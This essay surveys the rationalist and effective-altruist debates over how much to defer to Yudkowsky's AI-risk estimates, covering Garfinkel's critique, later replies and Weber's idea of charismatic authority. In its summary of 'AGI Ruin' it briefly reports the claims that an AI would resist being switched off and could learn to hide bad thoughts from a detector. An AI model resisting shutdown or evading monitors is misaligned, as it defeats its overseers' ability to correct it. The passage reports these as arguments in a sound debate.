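# How much weight to give the founders of AI safety: the community's debates over deference

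## The founders, their estimates and the idea of charismatic authority

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. A handful of writers argued that AI might cause extinction before many computer scientists took an interest in the possibility. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, still have great influence among people who work on the problem. How much influence they should have became the subject of heated public debate in 2022, after Yudkowsky announced that he saw almost no chance of human survival.

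### The founders and their communities

Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher and writer. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first set out to build a superhuman AI, then turned to alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue what its makers intend. By the end of 2020 its leaders judged that their latest research push had largely failed. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. Its leaders had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI. That change makes the argument about deference more important, because the persuasiveness of a public warning depends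 partly on who gives it, while specialists can check a theorem regardless of who wrote it.

Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought concerns about AI risk to academics and a wider public. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than other clever people who have thought about the subject for a long time. But he also named Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and spreading these concerns, and described the arguments in *Superintelligence* as somewhat fleshed-out versions of Yudkowsky's. If he is right, agreement between the two men is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their views independently.

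Most of the dispute has taken place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong began in 2009 and grew out of a series of essays on clear thinking that Yudkowsky wrote for an earlier group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Its regulars call themselves rationalists, and many of them first met the case for AI risk in his writing. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how their money or careers can do the most good. AI risk became one of the movement's main causes, and the two communities overlap heavily. Garfinkel's essay drew 194 comments on the EA Forum, more than any other post listed under the forum's heading for deference.

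### What it means to defer

To defer is to adopt another person's view, or move towards it, because that person holds it. Someone who is persuaded by an argument is not deferring, however famous its author. The definition in the EA Forum's *Epistemic deference* entry does cover a reader who finds the argument unpersuasive but moves towards the author's view anyway.

A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is half-jokingly called their p(doom). Suppose a reader has worked through the arguments and arrived at 10%. She then learns that a figure she respects says 95%, hears none of his reasons, and moves to 40%. If she took a weighted average of the two numbers, she gave his about 35% of the weight. Her odds of catastrophe rose sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, so she treated his saying "95%" as six times likelier if catastrophe is coming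 than if it is not. That is a substantive claim about how reliable his opinions are, and it is reasonable to ask her what supports it.

The 10% in this example is her independent impression, and the 40% is her all-things-considered view. In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2021), defined an independent impression as what a person would believe without adjusting for the mere fact that others disagree. It can take into account other people's reasons, as far as the person knows them. An all-things-considered view also counts other people's opinions as evidence. Aird gave the example of his own view that a permanent dystopia was plausibly more likely than extinction. He knew that few people who had studied such risks agreed, and he let the adjusted view guide his research and career. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry, the idea goes back to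 a comment on *Overcoming Bias*, before LessWrong existed, by a reader who complained that nobody had a word for an opinion before its holder factored in everyone else's.

When people give a number, they seldom say whether it takes other people's views into account. *The Problem*, a document setting out the case for alarm, quotes two figures side by side from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10%. On another occasion, he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. The two figures may be consistent if the lower one takes into account the views of colleagues who worry less, but the quotations alone do not settle this, so anyone who wants to defer to Hinton has to choose between them.

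Unlabelled numbers also make it easy to count one opinion many times. If ten friends hear the reader in the example say 40% and shift towards her, a survey of the group will show eleven worried people, even though the same outside opinion moved them all. This is a deference cascade, in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring.

In *Deferring*, a post on the EA Forum, Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes two motives for deferring. Epistemic deferring, the only kind discussed so far, means giving someone's judgement more weight than one's own because they are better placed to know, as a patient does with a doctor. Deferring to authority means going along with a view because of a formal or social expectation. An employee puts up a fire alarm because the boss or the law requires it, and a guest helping in the kitchen cuts carrots the cook's way without having to believe that it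 is better. Such deference lets large groups act together, and it doesn't affect what people privately believe as long as everyone understands what is happening.

People often confuse deferring for practical or social reasons with deferring to better judgement. A junior employee adopts the boss's assumption for a project and after some months believes it. A newcomer adopts a prominent person's opinion because it wins acceptance, but can tell himself he did so because that person has better judgement, which may be true. Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruists were especially prone to this confusion. They prize independent thought and so dislike asking anyone for plain obedience. He warned that groups unwilling to ask for obedience pressure people to share beliefs instead, which coordinates them less well and does more damage to their thinking. He was also less sure what to recommend in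 subjects that lack agreed measures of progress. Alignment is such a subject by Yudkowsky's own account, so the ordinary advice to trust the expert is weakest there.

### The two essays of spring 2022

In the title of an essay published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that survival was out of reach. He gave no exact figure, but he described doubling the chances of survival as taking them from 0% to 0%. Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he was serious. He later endorsed a comment that treated only the title and the closing answer as a joke. In a discussion published in November 2021, he had already called the situation incredibly grim.

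The essay contains little argument for the estimate itself. Yudkowsky dismissed Paul Christiano's alignment proposals in one sentence, as too complicated to work in practice. He wrote slightly more about Chris Olah's research into the inner workings of neural networks. At best, he wrote, it would let someone at a leading laboratory raise a speculative warning; managers would ask what could be done, nobody would know, and the project would go on because rivals were close behind. He based both judgments on a general rule about unfamiliar engineering, which he compared to rocketry and computer security. Under this rule, a plan that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in real life. Engineers will recognise the spirit of that rule, but it is thin evidence for a probability near zero. An undecided reader who finished the essay convinced of doom was mostly taking Yudkowsky's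 word for it.

He spent most of the essay on how to behave if the estimate is right. He defined "dignity" as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity whether it moves them from 1:100,000 to 2:100,000 or from 1:2 to 1:1 (a rise in the chance of survival from a third to a half). Effort therefore keeps its value even when success looks remote. He argued that people should not stake everything on a convenient assumption, because they rarely stop at one. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for less than 1% of possible futures. Nor should they lie to keep up morale or break ethical rules in desperation, since he thought no such act would save anyone. One reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took the bleak estimate and the log-odds goal as given and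 objected only that the proposed frame of mind was demoralising.

Yudkowsky (2022) supplied the missing argument two months later. *AGI Ruin*, published on 5 June, lists 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level general ability, will kill everyone. Nine concern the stakes, 27 the technical difficulties and seven the state of the field. He set a very low standard for success and would accept a powerful AI that did one decisive job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the problem was soluble in principle, and that ordinary science would solve it given a century and unlimited retries.

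Yudkowsky argues that because suitable chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, five more groups will be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. A careful group therefore gains little by abstaining or by building something weak and harmless. It needs an AI strong enough to stop all the others, a step he calls a "pivotal act", and an AI that strong is dangerous by nature. A serious mistake with such a system would kill everyone, so its builders have to succeed on the first attempt that matters.

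They also have to train beforehand, on systems too weak to kill anyone, and hope that good behaviour carries over to a far more capable one. Yudkowsky expects that it will not, and his main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, yet it produced people who invented contraception. Their abilities carried over to a new environment without the "goal" of the process that shaped them. He argues that inspecting the system would not solve the problem, because nobody can read what goes on inside a large neural network, and training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

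A reader can examine these claims and reject some of them, which was hardly possible with the April essay. Readers must still take parts of the argument on trust. Yudkowsky assumes that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. He sometimes simply asserts a negative, for instance that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. He relies heavily on one historical case, evolution. He also never calculates how the 43 points combine, so a reader who grants each of them some force has only Yudkowsky's confidence to go on when forming an overall estimate. Even a sympathiser, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, found the list rather long and more concerned with open technical problems than with the basics. A reader without the training to judge those problems may, in practice, have to choose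 between deferring to Yudkowsky and deferring to someone else.

The last seven points of *AGI Ruin* are about people, including Yudkowsky himself. He wrote that he had worked out the dangers without prompting, and that funders could not tell good alignment research from bad without his supervision. Reading the list would not make anyone a core researcher, he argued, because the test was whether a person could have written it unprompted. Apparently nobody else had, although he had left it unwritten for about five years. He acknowledged that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken, and he presented it as a misfortune that the whole burden had fallen on "one tired guy with health problems".

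These passages are in tension. Yudkowsky clearly wanted colleagues who would find the flaws in his reasoning without waiting for him. In the April essay, when an imaginary questioner asked which picture of the world to believe, he had replied that they should find out what was true and let nothing else count. He had also been sarcastic about the effective altruist's habit of blending one person's opinion with the weighted opinions of others. Yet he told his readers that, as far as he could see, none of them was his equal at the most important task.

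### Weber's three grounds of authority

A founder's claim to rare personal insight, addressed to the community they helped create, invites comparison with Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority. Weber (1864–1920) classified authority by what makes people regard it as legitimate. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the English title of part of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, he distinguished three pure types. Under legal authority, people obey rules, and obey officials only within the powers that the rules give their office. Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of long custom, and people owe loyalty to whoever holds the customary position. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one individual, whom followers treat as having powers that ordinary people lack. Weber did not use the term as an insult, and applied it to prophets, war heroes, shamans and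 a certain kind of intellectual. His definition depends only on the followers' attitude, whatever outsiders think of the leader's gifts. He did not expect any of the three types to occur in pure form.

Charisma is unstable because it can fade when the leader goes too long without success, and because the leader will eventually die. A following that lasts goes through what Weber called routinization. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* entry defines this as the process that turns charisma into a settled structure of authority, based on either tradition or legal rules. Disciples become clergy with incomes, and the founder's prestige passes to an office or a line of heirs.

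Weber's scheme may not fit AI safety well, because he defined authority as the likelihood that people will obey commands, and a forecast is not a command. He also expressly excluded influence that comes from skill in discussion. But he admitted that the boundary is gradual and that even the leading figure of a salon can come close to having authority. Cotton-Barratt's newcomer, who adopts a prominent person's opinion to gain acceptance, is a similar borderline case.

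The debates that followed the two essays therefore raise two questions. The first is how much weight someone who cannot fully check the founders' reasoning should give their estimates. The second is whether the founders' authority comes from arguments that have survived scrutiny, or whether the community is managing the standing of a charismatic leader. Answering the second question may not settle the first, because a leader with devoted followers may be right about AI, and a writer may be wrong even when readers test every step of the argument.

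## The case for giving founders no extra weight

In June 2022, about two weeks after *AGI Ruin* appeared, Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, his case against treating Yudkowsky as a special authority. He had written most of it in response to the April essay, which he thought had alarmed people largely because of who wrote it.

### What Garfinkel claimed

His thesis, that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more deference than those of other clever people with long experience of the subject, is narrow. Yudkowsky's opinion still counts under this rule. So does that of Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time and whom one commenter put forward as a second very capable researcher with much the same estimate. (Another commenter doubted that Soares added much independent evidence, since MIRI was unlikely to have a director who disagreed.)

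Suppose ten people fit Garfinkel's description. Nine of them put the risk at 5% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. A newcomer who weighs all ten equally arrives at about 14%. If she gives Yudkowsky five times the weight of each of the others, she arrives at about 39%. Garfinkel was arguing against giving him that extra weight. He also had doubts about the equal-weight average, because people who choose to spend years on AI risk may be more worried than the evidence warrants.

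Garfinkel put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high, and said his views were volatile. He did not claim to have a better forecasting record than Yudkowsky. He urged people to read Yudkowsky's arguments and acknowledged that Yudkowsky had often warned against too much deference.

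Garfinkel saw two obvious reasons to give Yudkowsky extra weight. Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else, and he had developed many of the original arguments. But Garfinkel believed that a poor forecasting record at least cancelled these advantages.

Garfinkel worried that inflated estimates of the risk would lead people to neglect other dangers, including other ways AI could cause catastrophe. They could also leave members of the community anxious and alienated, and deter recruits by making the community look irrational or cultish. He later added a small chance that somebody convinced of imminent doom would do something drastic and harmful. Underestimating the risk would also do harm, and far more of it if Yudkowsky is right. Garfinkel's concerns are therefore reasons to want an accurate estimate, but they are not evidence that the accurate estimate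 is lower than Yudkowsky's.

### Two forecasts that failed

Garfinkel offered six examples and regarded two as fairly clear failures. One concerns molecular nanotechnology, or machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He pointed to instruments that could already position single atoms, and noted that Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea, was by then suggesting 2013. Yudkowsky thought the technology could destroy the planet and considered deliberate misuse virtually certain. His solution was to build a superintelligent AI first. Garfinkel understood this race to be a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

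Nobody had built such machines by 2010, so Yudkowsky had the date wrong, and his claim that people would misuse them was never tested.

The other clear failure is a 2001 forecast in which Yudkowsky expected his own small team to develop an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. No one had built such an AI by 2020. A commenter who defended him noted that the passage was labelled as only a guess, and read the window as a 70% range. On that reading the miss is weak evidence, because even a well-calibrated forecaster misses a 70% range three times in ten. The claim about who would succeed is harder to excuse. Predicting that anyone would build a transhuman AI within twenty years was already ambitious, and expecting a handful of people at a new institute to do it took enormous faith in their ideas.

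Garfinkel found that the institute's technical writing showed the same faith. In 2001 the institute was promoting Flare, a programming language intended for building AI, and promised that it would let programmers solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, replied that the premise was ludicrous but that almost nobody had put any effort into Flare. Garfinkel did not know whether Yudkowsky had written the promise himself, so Flare is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement.

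*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's theory of how to build a mind, is more clearly his own. By 2005 he was telling potential recruits that its successor might let the project manage with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Gwern defended this work as an attempt to find out what a provably safe AI would need, and said that Yudkowsky had never denied that other methods could produce a dangerous one. Garfinkel replied that nobody seemed to have built anything significant on it in the decade and a half since. He admitted that he had not properly read the paper, and put the chance that he would eventually want to correct something in his post at around 50%.

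### The disputed examples

Garfinkel gave three more examples of forecasts or arguments that were still unresolved but that he thought already looked overconfident. One came from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to set off a sudden leap in AI.

Another concerns the case for AI risk as it stood in the early 2010s. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% then. Garfinkel thought that the arguments of the time had too many gaps to support very high estimates, and that Yudkowsky wrote as if they had none. Many of the arguments assumed a fast takeoff, meaning a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days or months. Researchers had since come to find that assumption less compelling. But a 50% estimate treats survival as being as likely as doom, so the complaint that Yudkowsky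 treated the case as nearly decisive rests more on the tone of his essays than on his number.

A commenter replied that the argument works almost as well if the jump takes four years instead of a week. Garfinkel then cited a 2016 exchange in which Yudkowsky, debating the economist Bryan Caplan, listed rapid gains in capability among his premises. He also pointed out that Bostrom discusses fast takeoff in *Superintelligence* before he discusses what goals an AI might have. The commenter agreed that a takeoff of between a week and ten years was a core premise of the early case. With the premise defined that broadly, they disagreed less about what Yudkowsky had assumed than about whether the assumption was reasonable.

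The remaining case is technical. Some arguments for AI risk start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in decision theory. Under the theorem, an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. An agent that breaks the conditions may lose by its own standards. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it holds what it started with, minus the fees, and then repeat the process indefinitely. People inferred from these "coherence arguments" that a highly capable AI would pursue some goal relentlessly, and Yudkowsky put one of the arguments at the start of a 2016 introduction to AI risk.

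The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem alone rules out almost nothing. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score entire histories of the world, so the theorem is as consistent with a harmless machine as with a ruthless one. Garfinkel found this convincing and concluded that Yudkowsky had overrated the argument. One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Yudkowsky had never treated the theorem as sufficient, and that the argument rests mainly on competition and economic efficiency. After reading that defence and a comment from Shah, Garfinkel said he would add caveats to the example or leave it out.

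He had candidly told readers to disregard any example if they thought his criticism of the underlying argument was unfair. But these examples can do little for the people he most wanted to help. A newcomer who cannot judge whether a fast takeoff is plausible cannot tell whether Yudkowsky was overconfident about it, and a specialist who can judge has much less need of anybody's track record. For newcomers, the case has to rest mostly on the failed forecasts.

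Garfinkel's final complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but as Garfinkel remembered it, he had explained why he was slow to see the dangers of AI, not why his forecasts had failed. Yudkowsky's defender thought the complaint made no sense for the disputed examples, since Yudkowsky still believed those arguments and could hardly apologise for them. For the early forecasts, the defender cited a passage that he read as Yudkowsky admitting he had been badly wrong and had known nothing then about cognitive biases or assigning probabilities.

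Another commenter pointed out that a bad prediction still counts as part of a forecaster's record after he disowns it, but how he explains the mistake also matters. If Yudkowsky had said that he was merely unlucky and would reason the same way again, people would have more reason to expect him to repeat it. Garfinkel had looked for an essay on what Yudkowsky had learned from the nanotechnology scare about predicting extinction, and had not found one. The passage his critic supplied, which the critic himself called obscure, answers part of that complaint. In it, Yudkowsky admits in general terms that his method was bad, but he does not discuss whether a second forecast of extinction might share the faults of the first.

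### How much the record can prove

Garfinkel twice pointed out that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he finished revising the nanotechnology essay. One commenter, who believed Yudkowsky had first written it in 1996 at around seventeen, compared quoting it to digging up somebody's school essays. The commenter admitted that as a teenager he had thought any given nuclear power plant quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel rejected the comparison, arguing that very few people that age decide a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation in response and spend years working on it.

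Another commenter accepted the contrast but thought it favoured Yudkowsky, because it is worse to hold an alarming belief and do nothing about it than to act on it. Acting on a belief shows that a person is serious, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate. The best reason to still consider the old forecast is that it resembles the current one. Both times, Yudkowsky held, against most informed opinion, that a new technology would soon destroy humanity unless a small group found the answer in time. How much the resemblance should count depends on how much he changed between the ages of twenty and forty-two, and neither side had a good way to measure that.

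The selection of examples is a more serious problem. Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the method was fair for someone who is already highly respected and often advertises his successes. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes a hundred predictions at 90% confidence will get about ten wrong, which is more than enough for a list like Garfinkel's. A reader who sees only the failures cannot tell this forecaster from a reckless one.

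Garfinkel later explained how he had chosen the examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and had formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He kept hearing that Yudkowsky had an exceptional record, and wanted newcomers to know about the other side. He wrote down the cases that came to mind, and dropped the claim that they were representative when he realised he could not show it. The examples therefore only illustrate a view he had already formed.

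When Garfinkel restated that pattern after the discussion, a commenter objected that the two convincing examples came from the same very early stage. This seems right. The examples are about two years apart and not really independent, because fear of nanotechnology was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for hurrying to build a superintelligent AI. Evidence about his later career has to come from the cases from 2008, the early 2010s and 2016, and informed people still disagree about those. Garfinkel showed that Yudkowsky was wildly overconfident as a very young man, but not that this happened at each stage of his career.

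The thesis that Yudkowsky deserves no more weight than other people who have thought long about AI risk also requires some idea of how well those people forecast, and nobody made that comparison. The defender who objected to the school-essay tactic said that he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. Somebody replied that this would be a good idea if done politely. Without such posts, a reader knows that Yudkowsky has made bad forecasts but not whether his peers have made fewer.

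Garfinkel conceded much of this in a long comment after the discussion. He agreed that it was fair to call his central thesis under-supported, because he had done little to weigh the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's experience and originality. In a second version, he would either defend the overall claim properly or present the post as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates", and he would describe how he found the examples. About fast takeoff, he would claim only that high confidence in it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, when its proponents had not yet dealt with many possible objections.

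He stood by his claims that exaggerated fear of AI can do real damage and that deference to Yudkowsky shapes many people's views. He still thought that the track records of influential thinkers deserve public discussion, and that Yudkowsky's suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also maintained that being early to an idea does not guarantee reliable predictions about it, and that the good that people have done is not in itself a reason to defer to them.

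He illustrated the last point by imagining that Yudkowsky had published none of his writing, and that a freak magnetic storm had planted the same ideas in his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would have had no influence, but his beliefs would have been just as accurate, so Garfinkel saw no reason to defer to him less. A commenter replied that this leaves out some evidence, because by choosing to publish, Yudkowsky showed that he could tell which ideas were important. Someone who repeatedly does things that turn out to matter probably has accurate beliefs about what matters. That is a fair correction, but it supports trusting him on what to worry about more than on how likely it is to happen.

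Garfinkel's retreat leaves him with a weaker but still useful conclusion. Several of the post's critics agreed with him that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. One of them advised readers to move towards Yudkowsky's probabilities without adopting them, and to think "we're probably doomed" where he would say 99%. When a forecaster's friends and critics agree that he overstates his confidence, it is reasonable to discount his figure, even if they disagree about how much he has to teach.

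### Errors outside AI

In August 2023, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog published a much broader attack, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, which readers on the two forums received very differently. He had been a devoted reader of Yudkowsky about two years earlier. As he learned more philosophy, he noticed that Yudkowsky seemed persuasive on subjects the blogger knew nothing about but unreasonable on almost every subject he did know. He concluded that a non-expert learns virtually nothing about who is right from hearing that Yudkowsky disagrees with most specialists. He would give Yudkowsky almost no weight, whereas Garfinkel had proposed giving him the same weight as his peers.

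His best-documented case concerns philosophical zombies, creatures physically identical to humans but without consciousness. Some philosophers argue that because such creatures are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Yudkowsky took this to commit them to epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects. He argued that this view is absurd, because if experiences played no part in causing people's descriptions of them, it would be a staggering coincidence for those descriptions to be correct.

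David Chalmers, the leading defender of the zombie argument, commented under the essay that he accepted the possibility of zombies but did not endorse epiphenomenalism. The blogger illustrates the difference by imagining a ghost who can make planets vanish by wishing. In a second imagined universe, the same planets vanish at the same moments, but there is no ghost. The two universes are physically identical, even though the ghost causes something in the first. Yudkowsky replied to Chalmers that accepting the possibility of zombies is logically equivalent to epiphenomenalism, because consciousness can be removed without any observable change only if it causes nothing observable.

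Some philosophers think that the possibility of zombies, together with other plausible premises, implies epiphenomenalism, so Yudkowsky's mistake is subtler than the blogger allows. But Yudkowsky had told his readers that he was not attacking a straw man, and the encyclopedia entry he cited in support contradicted him. He then treated belief in zombies as a sign of poor reasoning. He was more confident than his understanding of the position justified.

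The blogger's second target is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Soares. Roughly, an agent following it makes the choice that would be best if everyone who runs or simulates the same decision procedure got the same answer. The philosopher William MacAskill devised a thought experiment to argue against it. An agent must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb on the left because she expected the agent to go right, and left a note explaining this. Even though the agent can see the bomb, functional decision theory recommends the left box, because an agent disposed to go left would almost certainly have found no bomb there and saved $100.

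Most people find that recommendation insane, and it counts heavily against the theory. But Yudkowsky's support for the theory was not a blunder in the way that misreporting Chalmers was. Rival theories also give answers that many people find hard to accept, and Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein had by then defended functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal. The blogger admitted that he knew much less about this subject and relied mostly on other people's objections.

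Yudkowsky said in a Facebook debate that pigs are almost certainly not conscious, because they lack an "inner listener", a kind of self-reflection that he believed experience requires. The blogger cited evidence that mammals share the brain structures and patterns of activity that accompany consciousness in humans, and noted that most scientists who express a view consider all mammals conscious. Yudkowsky gave no comparable evidence, and described what he expected the specialists to argue instead of answering the arguments they had made. Nobody can yet check who is right, which is the problem with his near-certainty. Rob Wiblin, who took part in the debate, told him that since nobody knows what causes consciousness, he should say he was unsure.

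The physics charges are weaker. The blogger quoted Jacob Cannell, a critic with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, who said that Yudkowsky misunderstood the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The blogger then admitted he did not know what the Landauer limit was. Yudkowsky has disputed the charge, and readers who don't know the physics either can't judge the dispute for themselves.

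Commenters had already discussed quantum mechanics under Garfinkel's post. In 2008 Yudkowsky had declared it obvious that the many-worlds interpretation is true, meaning that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. One commenter called this another example of overconfidence, citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays but thought they were too certain. Paul Christiano replied that the claim wasn't part of a track record, because no result had come in to check it against. He thought Yudkowsky was broadly right about the physics but wrong to compare his certainty to our certainty that the Earth goes round the Sun.

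Errors of this kind reveal little about whether alignment is hard, since Yudkowsky has spent decades on that question and evidently much less time on pigs' minds, but they do reveal something about what he means when he calls a matter obvious. In each case he reasoned from first principles to a confident conclusion, dismissed specialists who disagreed, and faced no experiment that could correct him. His case for doom has the same features, so his mistakes about consciousness are more relevant to it than mistakes about medieval history would be. But the blogger chose the subjects from among those on which he disagreed with Yudkowsky, so his list has the same selection problem as Garfinkel's.

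The two critiques also shouldn't be counted as independent verdicts on Yudkowsky's AI forecasts, because the blogger said that AI was outside his expertise and took his list of failed predictions from Garfinkel. He also exaggerated one of them. Yudkowsky had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and considered its misuse virtually certain, but the blogger said Yudkowsky had predicted that it would kill us all by 2010. A reader who becomes more sceptical after reading both critics may be counting Garfinkel's research twice, much as Yudkowsky's followers count one person's views more than once when they defer to one another.

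The blogger's conclusion was milder than his title. He compared Yudkowsky to Robin Hanson, who he said often has ingenious ideas, but whom nobody feels comfortable simply believing. He wanted people to keep reading Yudkowsky but stop relying on him alone for their opinions on disputed subjects.

### Who is overconfident?

Bentham's Bulldog returned to the subject in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Soares, whom he thought overconfident. This time he gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction from misaligned AI, 2.6%. He called that figure insane and urged readers to consider careers in alignment. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, responded in an essay posted on the EA Forum by early 2026, accusing Bentham's Bulldog of overconfidence.

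The blogger had reached 2.6% by listing five ways in which humanity might escape and multiplying together the chances that each would fail.

| Way of escape | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones fail | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
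| A near miss leads people to shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| It is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Harms objected that Yudkowsky had named this pattern of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy" ten years earlier. Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. The same method can make extinction look likely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, it has a 63% chance of going extinct within a century. People who reason this way also tend to forget that when one step fails, the next is less likely to succeed. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than it looked. Harms complained that the blogger had nevertheless counted more training among his reasons to expect success at the next stage.

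The blogger knew about the fallacy and said he had allowed for it by estimating each chance on the assumption that the earlier escapes had failed. His numbers may seem reasonable, but the result doesn't deserve much confidence because modest changes to them alter it greatly. If the three middle chances fall by twenty percentage points each, to 50%, 50% and 40%, the risk rises from 2.6% to almost 11%.

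Harms also pointed out that the blogger was more confident of a good outcome than the average expert, and far more confident than several people he respected. This comparison is damaging because the blogger had criticised Yudkowsky for departing so confidently from the experts. It is a stronger objection than the fact that, in terms of odds, 2.6% is as far from an even bet as 97.4%. Distance from an even bet is a poor test of overconfidence, because most imaginable disasters never happen, and someone can give a particular one a low probability without claiming special insight.

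Harms thought it generally unwise to argue about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence was justified. He wrote that their confidence had no bearing on whether the book's thesis was true, and that the blogger knew almost nothing about the experience behind it, which included years of searching for solutions and finding none. But if that experience cannot be set out in a short book, outsiders can learn from it only by trusting the people who had it, so the reliability of those people matters a great deal. Harms accepted the consequence for the general public, and thought that any non-expert who comes away from the book about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is making an error.

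## The case for giving founders extra weight

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher then working at OpenAI, thought many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight. But he still downvoted Garfinkel's essay, and wrote the fullest reply to it in a long series of comments. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than other clever people who have thought about the subject, and Ngo called this thesis "transparently false".

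Part of the quarrel was over wording. The sentence Ngo quoted compared Yudkowsky with anyone who seems smart and has spent "a reasonable amount of time" on AI risk. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* now compares him with anyone who is smart and has spent "a large amount of time" on it, which describes far fewer people. But Ngo's objection applies to both versions, because he thinks Yudkowsky stands out even among experienced researchers.

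### Rare ideas and mixed records

Ngo believes that a very small number of people produce most of the important new ideas, and that effective altruists underestimate how small the number is. He blames hindsight, because the case for AI risk looks fairly obvious once somebody has laid it out. Readers don't notice how much worse they would have been at coming up with it, or how many foolish things they would have said along the way.

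Ngo thinks most researchers whose records look cleaner than Yudkowsky's have never made a big claim, largely because they lacked the early insights. He argues that opening up a new subject is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". If he is right, judging people by counting their errors favors those who kept quiet.

Suppose one writer proposes twenty strange ideas, four of which turn out to be true and important, while a cautious colleague makes five safe predictions and gets them all right. Anyone looking for something worth studying should read the first writer despite his sixteen errors, so Ngo is right to that extent. But although original thinkers have to make many wrong guesses, they don't have to be sure of them. If the writer gave each idea a 20% chance, he was perfectly calibrated, but if he gave each one 90%, he badly misled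 any reader who relied on his numbers.

Ngo replied that top experts are often badly calibrated even when they understand their field very well. Influential people also have reasons to sound certain, such as recruiting colleagues or resisting pressure to conform. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Yudkowsky is overconfident or is reporting his independent impression while everybody else reports an all-things-considered view. Suppose a researcher would give a claim a 90% probability on his own reading of the evidence, but 50% after allowing for his colleagues' doubts. If he publishes the 90%, he looks reckless beside someone who reached 50% by averaging other people's opinions. Readers then learn to trust the second person, who has added nothing of his own, and the community ends up deferring to people who are deferring to others.

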